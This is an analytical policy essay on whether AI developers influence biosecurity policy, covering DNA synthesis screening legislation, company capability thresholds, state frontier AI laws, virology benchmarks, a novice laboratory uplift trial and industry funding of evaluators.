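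The other signatories make it hard to treat the letter as a company project. They include Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and several former biological defence officials. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor also signed, although he co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about inflated claims for AI. Another signatory, Ben Brooks of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wrote of "unusual bedfellows" but thought the issue important and tractable, in a comment reproduced in the Center's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026).

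### What biosecurity experts wanted before AI money arrived

The letter's requests look much the same as what specialists wanted earlier, which suggests that developers have not changed the definition of the problem. In *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) trace the idea of screening to the early 2000s. In 2002, scientists in New York made poliovirus using only synthetic genetic material, and one of them described the work as a warning about terrorism. Two years later the Harvard biologist George Church proposed screening every order for synthetic DNA.

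In December 2006, nine years before OpenAI was founded, the US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended compulsory common standards for screening orders, vetting customers and keeping records. The letter requested the same three things almost twenty years later.

| Date | Proposal or rule | Checks | Records | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | George Church's proposal | Orders, with licences for machines and materials | Clearinghouse to look for related orders | Proposal only |
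| 2006 | National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity | Orders and customers | Yes | Recommended as compulsory |
| 2009 | International Gene Synthesis Consortium protocol | Orders and customers | 8 years | Voluntary, for members |
| 2010 | US health department guidance | Orders and customers | 8 years | Voluntary |
| 2024 | Federal framework | Orders and customers | At least 3 years | Condition of federal research money |
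| June 2026 | Open letter | Orders and customers | Yes, no period given | Law for all US suppliers |
| November 2026 | White House policy | Orders and customers | At least 8 years | Condition of federal research money |

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of DNA suppliers, wrote its protocol while the government was still drafting guidance. The government's draft came out eight days later, and the consortium found it largely consistent with its own rules. DNA companies also had mixed motives. According to Epstein and colleagues, an earlier industry group aimed both to reduce misuse and to lobby for sensible regulation, after Congress passed a smallpox law that suppliers thought was badly drafted. In 2009 two large suppliers proposed a cheaper, fully automatic check, then withdrew it when critics called it less effective. The industry helped write the rules that would apply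 to it, but those rules were still close to what independent scientists had recommended. The consortium's current chair, James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, signed the 2026 letter.

Governments have changed their definition of a dangerous sequence several times, and the reasons are on record. The 2010 guidance pointed suppliers to sequences from germs and toxins already controlled by law. The health department turned down requests for a broader definition because scientists could not yet say objectively which other sequences were harmful. By 2023 the definition included any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whatever organism it came from. A draft federal framework of April 2024 covered every sequence unique to a controlled agent, but after outside comments officials narrowed the final version to genes known to cause harm. In each case, science or public comment adequately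 explains the change.

AI changed the official reason for acting. President Biden's 2023 order on AI named the combination of AI and biotechnology as a pressing security risk and used it to justify the screening framework. President Trump cancelled that order in January 2025, but his May order on the safety of biological research kept the goal of screening and called for stronger enforcement. Screening remained a goal without the order that had tied it to AI, which suggests that the policy did not depend on developers' warnings.

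The pace of activity suggests outside influence more strongly. Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 from 2022 to early 2026. They apply the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that policy changes when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. In their account, the pandemic and AI drew attention to the problem, while voluntary industry rules had already supplied the solution. Six of the 18 actions came before the AI Safety Fund began in late 2023. The rest came while developers were spending more and their models were improving, and better models would have worried officials even without the grants.

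### Where the screening bill stands

The signatories wanted Congress to pass a law, and the main candidate is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it on January 29, 2026, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee (U.S. Senate, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill would give the Commerce Department one year to issue rules for anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the equipment to produce it, according to a summary by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) lists other provisions, including a place to test biosecurity tools at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a review of the government's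 existing biosecurity powers.

The bill originated outside the AI industry. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, write that a recommendation from the biotechnology commission partly inspired it, and ARI's summary connects it to the request for legislation in Trump's order of May 2025. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised the bill on February 5, four months before the open letter. OpenAI has also publicly supported it, but only after the specialists did, which suggests that the company joined an existing campaign rather than started one.

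Neither chamber had passed a compulsory screening bill by mid-November. H.R. 10197, a House bill on the same subject, went to the energy and commerce committee on August 31 (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). In July the House passed H.R. 3029, which directs NIST to develop voluntary screening standards, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*.

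The White House acted first, issuing a policy on November 5 that requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. NIST will set the standards and test the screening, and institutions that breach the policy can lose their funding. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* welcomes the policy but points out that it does not cover privately funded laboratories. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

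NTI wants Congress to merge the two compulsory bills and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. The signatories' one request was for action in the current term, but five months after the heads of the leading AI companies signed, Congress had not acted. Few bills pass quickly, so this doesn't show that the signatories lack influence, but it counts against the idea that the industry can get whatever definition of risk it wants.

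### Do developers exaggerate the danger to burden rivals?

Critics who accuse companies of exaggeration say that they overstate the risk and that this harms their rivals. On the first point, the June letter was more cautious than the news coverage of it. The signatories called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed", though they thought the trend hard to dispute. Mint opened its report by saying that executives were seeking protection against "biological threats posed by AI". Fortune reported in its headline that they had warned that AI makes it "too easy to design and create bioweapons", but they had not written that.

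The signatories cited evidence selectively. They said that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about technical laboratory procedures, which fits o3's result on the troubleshooting test. They did not mention the laboratory trial in which novices with AI did no better than novices without it. The phrase "genuinely mixed" covers that result, but a legislator who reads quickly is more likely to remember the comparison with virologists.

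Sceptics can also cite a finding, mentioned by Quiroz-Gutierrez, that biological agents account for 0.02% of all recorded terrorist attacks. The case for precaution, however, rests on how many people a single successful biological attack could kill, not on how common such attacks have been.

The letter would put no duty on the maker of an open-weight AI model. The costs would fall on DNA suppliers, and opponents quoted by Quartz object that small companies would struggle to afford compliance and that judgments about which sequences are dangerous are subjective. Mehta and Hopkins see a risk of regulatory capture, with large suppliers benefiting because they can absorb the costs more easily. Twist Bioscience, which already screens its orders, had four executives among the original signatories. Large DNA suppliers are therefore better placed than OpenAI to burden their rivals through this letter.

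The signatories include people with a stake in open models, who would have had little reason to support a disguised attack on open weights. Aviya Skowron, head of policy at EleutherAI, a research group known for publishing its models, signed, as did the chief AI officer of Meta, which has released open-weight models. Open models also make screening more valuable, since a control on physical DNA works whichever model a person used. ChinaTalk makes this argument about China, where AI companies publish more of their models and safeguards inside the models are harder to enforce.

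OpenAI's biodefence plan offers more support for the accusation. OpenAI says it wants to build defensive tools with trusted partners before "less responsible actors" can use similar capabilities for harm. It prefers "trusted access", in which it approves users, monitors them and can withdraw the service. A company can do all of this if it runs its model on its own computers, but very little of it if it publishes the model for download. If governments defined responsible handling of biological risk as trusted access, open-weight developers would fail to meet the standard even if their models were harmless. However, OpenAI presents trusted access as its own way of working and does not ask governments to require it of others.

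Neither the plan nor the letter proposes rules for AI models like those California adopted in SB 53, New York in the RAISE Act and the EU in its Code of Practice. In such rules, the definition of biological harm determines which developers bear the burden of compliance. Suppose a regulator had to classify one of the 2025 models that researchers have tested. A rule covering any model that can beat specialists on a written test would include it. A rule requiring proof of biological uplift might not, because the laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices. A rule requiring developers to monitor users would be nearly impossible to comply with for an open-weight version, whatever either study found.

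Exaggerating the danger therefore helps a company against its rivals only if the legal wording creates a duty that the rivals cannot meet. A developer's request for such wording, for example in its comments on a draft law, would be evidence of intent if its own research at the time showed that its models gave little help in making bioweapons. General warnings about bioweapons are much weaker evidence, because a company that sincerely feared its own models would issue them too.

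Concern about AI and biology predates the companies' recent spending. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Representative Anna Eshoo urged national security and science officials to address biosecurity risks caused by AI. The Trump administration has been suspicious of AI regulation, yet its AI Action Plan treats screening of synthetic DNA as a critical safeguard, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*.

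### Money, expertise and people who change jobs

Developers can influence officials without giving grants, because they know more than outsiders about what their models can do and they hire people who know how governments work. Researchers who attributed all of this influence to grants would misidentify its cause and so recommend the wrong remedy.

Comparing what an organisation said before and after it received money is one way to isolate the money's effect. NTI and the World Economic Forum called for a shared international system of DNA screening in 2020, six years before OpenAI's grant, so the grant cannot have caused NTI's support for screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins testified in 2021 for a Maryland bill that would have certified DNA suppliers. The state's technology council opposed it, partly because it said the matter needed federal rules rather than a patchwork of state laws,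 and the bill's sponsors withdrew it. The 2026 signatories also warned against a patchwork, but used the warning to argue for a federal law.

Funding can also determine which of its sincere opinions an organisation has the staff to pursue, an effect the comparison cannot detect. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals for DNA security of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation whose founders signed the letter. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. These are specialists' goals, with no obvious influence from AI companies. But if developers funded only work of this kind, officials would hear more from people who study DNA supply and less from people who study limits on models, even though nobody had changed their mind.

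A company's private briefing on what its model can do is harder to challenge than a formal comment, because few outsiders can check it. Officials narrowed the 2024 screening framework in response to comments, but those came through a formal process that rivals and critics could also join. OpenAI promises "policy-relevant evidence" about where AI helps and where governments need more controls. Officials need that evidence, and they would depend on the company for it even if OpenAI had never made a grant. Public funding for independent testing would reduce this dependence more than a ban on corporate donations would.

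Matt Clifford, who welcomed the AI Biosecurity Lab on Anthropic's behalf, shows how people can carry influence between governments and companies. According to Reid, he was the British prime minister's AI adviser until "last June". He knows how Downing Street makes decisions and whom to call there, and Anthropic would have gained that knowledge by employing him even if it had pledged nothing to the lab. A former adviser can also explain to a company what a government will and will not accept.

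His move does not show that Anthropic shaped the lab. To establish that, an investigator would need to know whether he worked on biosecurity while in government, whether officials had proposed the lab before he left, and what contact he had with them afterwards. Public health experts would have recommended the lab's emphasis on detection and vaccines even without him. The evidence of influence would be much stronger if the papers showed that officials had first planned a body to test AI models for biological risk and dropped the idea after meeting Anthropic.

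## Do developers end up setting the tests they are held to?

A government that relies on a company for evidence about the company's models may also come to rely on its tests. Critics describe a sequence in which a developer writes its own capability thresholds, pays for evaluations to compare its models with them and publishes its methods. Industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum then turn the common practice into guidance, and legislators require each developer to follow its own safety framework. The first and last steps are on the public record, but the steps between them are harder to establish, partly because neither California's nor New York's law names a biological test or a passing score.

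### How OpenAI and Anthropic word their thresholds

OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, are based on similar ideas. The table compares OpenAI's 2025 framework with the version of Anthropic's policy in force in mid-2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Meaningful help to people with basic technical training in creating known biological or chemical threats | Significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, in making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it |
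| Higher threshold | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or engineering a threat without human intervention | Substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state |
| Point of comparison | Tools available in 2021 | No fixed year in the definition |
| Who decides | Company leadership, with an internal advisory group and oversight by a board committee | The chief executive and a designated "responsible scaling officer" |

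The wording of a threshold affects which models meet it. Anthropic's lower threshold covered the whole path from getting a weapon to using it, while OpenAI's stops at creation. A model that helped a novice make a dangerous germ but not release it would fit OpenAI's definition more clearly than Anthropic's.

OpenAI's use of 2021 as a fixed baseline also matters. Suppose that, starting from the tools of 2021, each of five successive models makes a novice 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the one before (an invented figure). Testers who compared each model only with its predecessor would find a small gain every time and might never call it significant, but if they compared the fifth model with the tools of 2021, they would find that it made success about 3.7 times as likely (1.3 to the fifth power). A company that does not fix the baseline can therefore release more capable models for years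 without crossing a threshold.

Neither company's definition put a number on "meaningful" or "significant" help, so each had wide discretion in judging its own results. Both also kept the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards, though OpenAI promised to announce any such change. Both chose caution in 2025, but they were free to decide otherwise.

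### How company practice became law

California enacted the first of the American laws, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. The legislature said it was building on what companies already did. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the law, legislators found that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks "an industry best practice". They also found that some companies' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient, so they made reporting compulsory.

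SB 53 requires large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify dangerous capabilities. It must also describe how the company uses outside assessors, applies safeguards and protects its models from theft. The law leaves the content of these descriptions to the company, but the framework must cover biology because the legal definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological weapons.

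In its amended RAISE Act, the New York State Legislature repeated California's finding about best practice almost word for word and listed the same topics. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had signed a different version in December 2025 while complaining that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended Act on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says it "closely tracks" the Californian law in many respects. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as largely similar, apart from one large addition, a compulsory audit.

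The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can choose to sign the code as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models write their own frameworks and set their own risk levels, but they must all assess the risks listed in the code, including biological weapons.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
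|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the framework | The developer | The developer | The developer | The signatory |
| Must the company follow it? | Yes | Yes, with penalties of up to $1m, then up to $3m | Yes | Yes, for signatories |
| Outside scrutiny | The company describes its use of third parties | The company describes its use of third parties | Yearly independent audit of compliance | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
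| Timing | Enacted September 2025 | In effect from January 2027 | Framework and audit duties from January 2028 | Published July 2025 |

All four sets of rules therefore support the critics' claim that companies write the standard they must meet. New York's attorney general can seek a penalty when a developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". If two companies released identical models without strong safeguards, and only one had promised those safeguards at that level of ability, only that company would break the law. Precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones, so the laws may reward vagueness.

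A company can also change its framework. California and New York require it to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days, but neither requires an official to approve the change first. If a framework allows the company to relax its safeguards when a rival does, using that exception may count as compliance.

The laws do add duties that voluntary frameworks lacked. Both states forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. When large developers release a model, they must summarise the results of their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. They may black out trade secrets and security details, but they must explain why and keep the full version for five years. Outsiders can use this material to show that a company has lowered its own standard, even where the law allows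 the change.

Illinois is the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor who checks compliance will ask whether the company did what it said it would do. This constrains the company, but the auditor does not have to judge whether the threshold was sensible. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audits start in 2028 and describes the three state laws together as a de facto national standard.

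The role of industry bodies is less clear. California and New York ask developers to explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The Frontier Model Forum published a brief on biological safety thresholds in May 2025, so a company could cite its own trade body's advice as the consensus. But the brief appeared only four months before California enacted SB 53, and by then the largest developers had been publishing frameworks for well over a year. California's legislators credited the companies and did not mention the Forum.

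There is also little sign that biosecurity spending produced these laws. OpenAI and Anthropic would have had frameworks for legislators to copy even if they had never paid for a grant or a test. Politics explains more. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, and appointed a working group, whose recommendations SB 53 carried out. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee called SB 53 "much narrower" than the vetoed bill and "very light-touch". Companies may well have lobbied for that outcome, but ending their spending on virology tests would not affect their lobbying.

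### The Virology Capabilities Test

The most influential biological test, the Virology Capabilities Test, was developed outside the companies, though partly with their money. It measures how well a model can work out what went wrong in a virology experiment. Its makers came mainly from two nonprofits, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, according to the Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reports that the Forum supported the work through the AI Safety Fund, but gives no amount.

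SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the team built its virology test. Sixty-eight virologists, with almost six years of research experience on average, contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. The team then removed any question that a non-expert could answer by searching the web, and left out a small amount of material it considered too hazardous. Of the remaining 322 questions, 221 included an image.

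The team next gave expert virologists questions matched to their specialities, and the experts averaged 22.1%. On the full test, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6% and an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33.6%. When each model was compared with each expert on the questions that expert had answered, o3 did better than 94% of the experts, Gemini 81% and Claude 75%.

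The low human score needs careful interpretation. Each answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, so an expert could lose marks for a reasonable minority view, and SecureBio found some questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the key. Scientists also ask colleagues for help. If three experts each had an independent 22.1% chance of knowing an answer, the chance that at least one knew it would be about 53% (1 − 0.779³), which is higher than o3's score. That figure is optimistic, because real colleagues share blind spots and would have to recognise the right answer. Still, an AI that outscores an individual expert may not outperform a laboratory. Open Philanthropy's small grant for SecureBio's AI testing was for a study of how well experts perform as a group.

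Developers soon adopted the Virology Capabilities Test. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists it among the three public biology benchmarks that developers use most. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited SecureBio's tests in documents about their models or their risk management. Witnesses and legislators also referred to the Virology Capabilities Test at a House committee hearing on AI and biology.

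Developers still decide how to use the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives results for a later version with 279 questions. It leaves out the 172 that need images, so the results cover only 107 questions, or 38% of the test. The report discloses this and warns against treating the score as a result for the full test. To get comparable scores, a regulator would have to specify which version to use and how to run it.

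SecureBio has also built several newer tests that it does not publish. Secrecy stops developers from training their models on the answers and keeps sensitive questions away from people who might misuse them. It also means few outsiders can check whether the questions test for dangerous abilities or just for skill in difficult biology.

### The laboratory trial of novices

The largest public experiment on biological uplift had a different mix of funders. Hong and colleagues received grants from the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Most of them worked at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, and one of the two senior authors also listed an affiliation with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

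The trial gave its 153 novices 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. An independent statistician assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Each person worked alone, with no instructions beyond a goal. The people judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The trial's main result is that four people finished with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%). The ratio between these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a model that cuts a novice's chance of finishing by three quarters or one that multiplies it by more than two and a half. The investigators had planned for far higher completion rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the 6.6% rate observed without AI, a model that doubled a novice's odds, raising completion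 to about 12%, would have produced a statistically significant result only 36% of the time.

Other measures from the same trial favoured AI.

| Measure of help | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

People with AI also grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. These secondary results deserve less weight, because the investigators did not correct for making several comparisons, and the people who attended regularly may have differed in other ways. Still, a developer could use this one trial to argue that its model gives no "meaningful" help, by counting only finished work, or that it gives some, by counting progress.

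The industry had several ways to influence the trial's design. The investigators consulted the funders on some aspects, and they thanked 15 employees of six AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) for help with design and operations. An advisory board authorised publication, and two of its ten members represented the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio. The Forum had earlier described this board as independent and said the board would review the results and decide whether and when to publish them. But a board that includes a funder's representative is not fully independent, even if the funder is heavily outnumbered.

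The design nevertheless made it hard for a funder to steer the result. The investigators registered their main measure of success before the work began and fixed their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. They lowered the standard for one task after the trial had ended, but before they learned the group assignments. They say the funders had no authority over the design. Their main statistical test looked only for a benefit from AI, which would be an odd choice for anyone hoping to show that the models were harmless.

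### Did the results suit the payers?

The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for both measurements, and their results support opposite conclusions about the need for safeguards. The laboratory trial would suit a developer that wanted to release models with few safeguards, while the virology test would suit one that wanted officials to take its warnings seriously and would also publicize how capable its model is. Based on the virology test, SecureBio recommended that public models should not give expert guidance on the methods most useful for mass harm, which would limit what developers can offer.

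This makes it unlikely that the Forum bought a particular answer, but it may have gained a choice of evidence to cite. The June letter to Congress mentioned only the comparison with virologists, and a company arguing against strict rules could mention only the trial. Hong and colleagues tried to limit this use of their work by warning that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, since newer models and better tools could help novices more.

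The virology test comes closest to completing the critics' sequence in Europe. SecureBio (2026) announced that the European Commission's AI Office had hired a group of organisations, including SecureBio, to develop evaluations of biological and similar threats for enforcing the AI Act. Over three years, SecureBio will supply tests that include the Virology Capabilities Test. Another member of the group, Nemesys Insights, had earlier developed about 1,000 questions on bacterial threats with support from the same AI Safety Fund. So two of the organisations that will supply the regulator's tests have built earlier tests with money that came partly from companies it supervises.

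Developers have real but narrow influence over the tests they are held to. The AI Office chose the group through a public tender. SecureBio and its partners wrote the virology questions with outside virologists, and the developers' models did not look harmless when they were later tested. It would be more worrying if companies had helped to choose a pass mark, but the AI Office has not announced one.

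### Tests that public bodies and philanthropies have built

Governments have also built their own tests. In December 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute published a method for assessing models on long, open-ended scientific tasks instead of short exam questions. Hong and colleagues cite a 2025 report from the Institute as one of the few earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work, all of which were small or short. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation gave SecureBio a contract for biological research and development before the European award.

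Much of this public work still depends on the same small group of specialists. Mueller and Donoughe list SecureBio's income in 2025 as a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, several grants from the Frontier Model Forum, licence fees from several developers and the two government contracts. They also briefed American officials who were working on biological standards. A government that pays SecureBio can decide what it wants measured, unlike a reader of a company's safety report. But developers also pay SecureBio, and the government would struggle to find many suppliers with the same skills that don't work for developers.

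The best challenge to the existing tests comes from a philanthropy with no frontier model to sell. On September 12, 2026, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation gave University of Virginia researchers $3.4 million to investigate whether high benchmark scores predict what a person can do with a model, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. Stephen Turner, who leads the project, argues that companies, governments and funders base decisions about biological risk largely on those scores. Mueller and Donoughe agree that the link between scores and real danger is unproven.

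Turner's team plans to recruit about 150 students of biology and related subjects and randomly assign them to write or correct laboratory instructions with either a leading AI model or web search. A contractor, Signature Science, will score the instructions and then try to carry them out in a laboratory, without knowing which group wrote them. The work will use only harmless organisms and standard cells.

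This design separates the quality of a model's advice from the skill of the person following it, which the 2025 trial mixed together. Hong and colleagues' novices needed both good advice and manual skill, so a failure could come from either. Signature Science's staff already have the manual skill. If the AI group's instructions work more often, the advice is better, and any remaining gap between benchmark scores and novices' results is probably due to technique. If they work no more often, high benchmark scores would look like a poor guide to danger, and thresholds that rely on them would need revision. The students will have more training than the earlier novices, so the results will apply less to complete beginners.

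The Hewlett Foundation's grant to check the tests is also large for this field. If the latest round of the AI Safety Fund, the industry's joint fund, totalled close to $5 million, its grants averaged about $450,000. The Hewlett grant would then be about seven times that average.

### Could anyone but the developers have started?

Developers can reply that somebody had to go first, and that only they had the models and the knowledge to do so. This argument is strongest for experiments such as the 2025 trial, which needed models without their safety filters. It is also fairly strong for thresholds, because no government had set biological thresholds for AI models when Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in late 2023, and waiting for governments to act would have meant having none. But ARC Evals, the nonprofit that later became METR, also helped develop the idea of tying safeguards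 to measured capabilities and promoted it publicly in the same period.

The reply is weaker for the tests themselves. In June 2023, Emily Soice and colleagues published a study of whether chatbots could give non-scientists access to dangerous biology, almost eight months before OpenAI published its own early experiment with human participants. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, ran another study in 2024, and FutureHouse, a nonprofit, built a widely used set of biology questions that year. SecureBio needed virologists far more than it needed developers, and it recruited many of the virologists at a scientific conference.

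However, outsiders were slow. In April 2025, SecureBio published results showing that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the typical expert. For about fourteen months, there was no public evidence that a commercial model had passed that point. More public money in 2023, or developers paying for such a test sooner, might have shortened the delay.

Going first does not entitle developers to keep setting the standard. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center proposes that governments define the safety outcomes and that federal bodies supply technical standards to supplement private audits. Companies could still provide models and expertise, but they would no longer decide how much biological help is too much. New York has some room to move in that direction, since its Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules under the RAISE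 Act from January 2027. If the department required every company to use the same baseline, such as OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools, companies could no longer avoid a threshold by comparing each new model with the last.

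## Do organisations go easier on the developers that fund them?

Even if New York fixed a common baseline, somebody would still have to run the tests, and many of the groups that can run them take developers' money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies whose products they evaluate. There are only a few cases to show whether this makes AI evaluators more lenient. The effect of sponsorship is better documented in medicine and federal rule-making, and those findings suggest what to look for.

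### Evidence from medicine, rule-making and universities

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review from the medical evidence network Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. For illustration, if half of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67% of company-funded ones would.

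Poor methods did not explain the gap. Company-funded studies did about as well as the rest on standard checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to groups and whether they reported all their outcomes, and they reported satisfactory blinding more often. But their conclusions agreed with their results only 0.83 times as often as those of other studies. Comparing each study's conclusions with its data might therefore have revealed part of the bias, which a check of the methods alone would have missed.

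Cochrane's reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low, and their search ended in 2015. Sponsors were not assigned to studies at random, and companies' tendency to pay for trials of products they already expect to work may explain some of the gap. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, said in the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) that there was "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases".

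OpenAI pays for tests of its models, much as a drug company pays for studies of its own product. Grants for other work are closer to corporate charity. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) studied such charity in *Hall of Mirrors*, using American rule-making. Federal agencies must invite public comments on most proposed rules and consider them before deciding. The economists linked tax records of gifts from large companies' foundations to comments filed between 2003 and 2016, in a sample of 892 companies and 11,002 nonprofits.

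In the year after a gift, a nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on a rule that the donor company also commented on. The economists compared each company and nonprofit pair with the same pair at other times, so a long-standing shared interest cannot explain the rise. The nonprofit's comments were also more similar to the company's than other groups' comments were. When a recent grantee had commented, the agency's explanation of its final rule was closer to the company's comment too. The average company gave 8% of its foundation money to groups that commented on the same rules, so most corporate giving had no such link.

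In an earlier working paper, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2018) wrote that companies seem to use grants to "induce" favourable comments. The published version is more cautious and offers two explanations: nonprofits may change their comments in return for money, or companies may give to nonprofits that already agree with them just as a rule comes up. The economists doubt that companies could always time their gifts so precisely but do not rule it out. They also cannot show that the gifts changed the rules, only that officials discussed the rules in terms closer to the donor's.

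Either way, Bertrand and colleagues argue, officials who don't know about the gift will mistake the nonprofit's comment for an independent view. A Monsanto executive, writing about support for people who would defend the company's weedkiller, said the key was "keeping Monsanto in the background". The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio and OpenAI's grant to NTI are public, so an official who hears from either group can find out about the money. Disclosing a grant may help the donor's reputation, but it also reduces the harm that Bertrand and colleagues describe.

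The evidence on technology companies is weaker. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) looked at the funding of computer scientists at Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and the University of Toronto. Of the 33 who had published on the ethics of AI and whose funding was known, 19 (58%) had received money directly from a large technology company, a category that included OpenAI.

The same share of all AI researchers in the sample, 48 of 83, had received such money, so the companies do not seem to have singled out ethicists. The funding of another 16 ethics researchers was unknown, so the true share among ethicists could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. Abdalla and Abdalla measured who had taken the money, not whether it changed what anyone wrote, and they say they cannot prove an intention to influence. They point out that Google once questioned critical research because its rival Oracle had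 funded the group behind it, so at least one technology company accepts that funding can bias research.

### How the SecureBio grant works

SecureBio is the clearest test case in biosecurity because the OpenAI Foundation funds its outbreak detection team while another of its teams tests AI models, including OpenAI's. The foundation's $17.2 million covers about a year of the detection team's work. It will pay for faster results, more sequencing, nasal swab collection in three more cities, and outside consultants to look for gaps in the system. SecureBio also hopes to show governments and philanthropies what a full-scale version would cost.

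The money can be spent only on detection, so it does not reach the evaluation team, which has separate leadership, budgets and deliverables. But the Foundation still has a financial connection to OpenAI through its stake, and their boards are nearly identical. If the stake is worth $130 billion, a 1% fall in its value would cost the Foundation $1.3 billion, about 76 times the size of the grant. One biosecurity evaluation is very unlikely to cause such a fall, but the Foundation has a much larger financial interest in OpenAI's reputation than in any single recipient.

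The grant also grew out of a conversation with OpenAI. Jeff Kaufman, who works on SecureBio's detection programme, first spoke to Yo Shavit in May 2025, when Shavit worked on national security policy at the company. When Kaufman shared his notes, his team's main response was "maybe start with not making models that can do that?" Shavit introduced Kaufman to Wojciech Zaremba, and the talks continued after Shavit and Zaremba moved to the Foundation. Kaufman says that Shavit did not want to influence the evaluation team and asked to review SecureBio's conflict-of-interest policies to check that they were strong enough.

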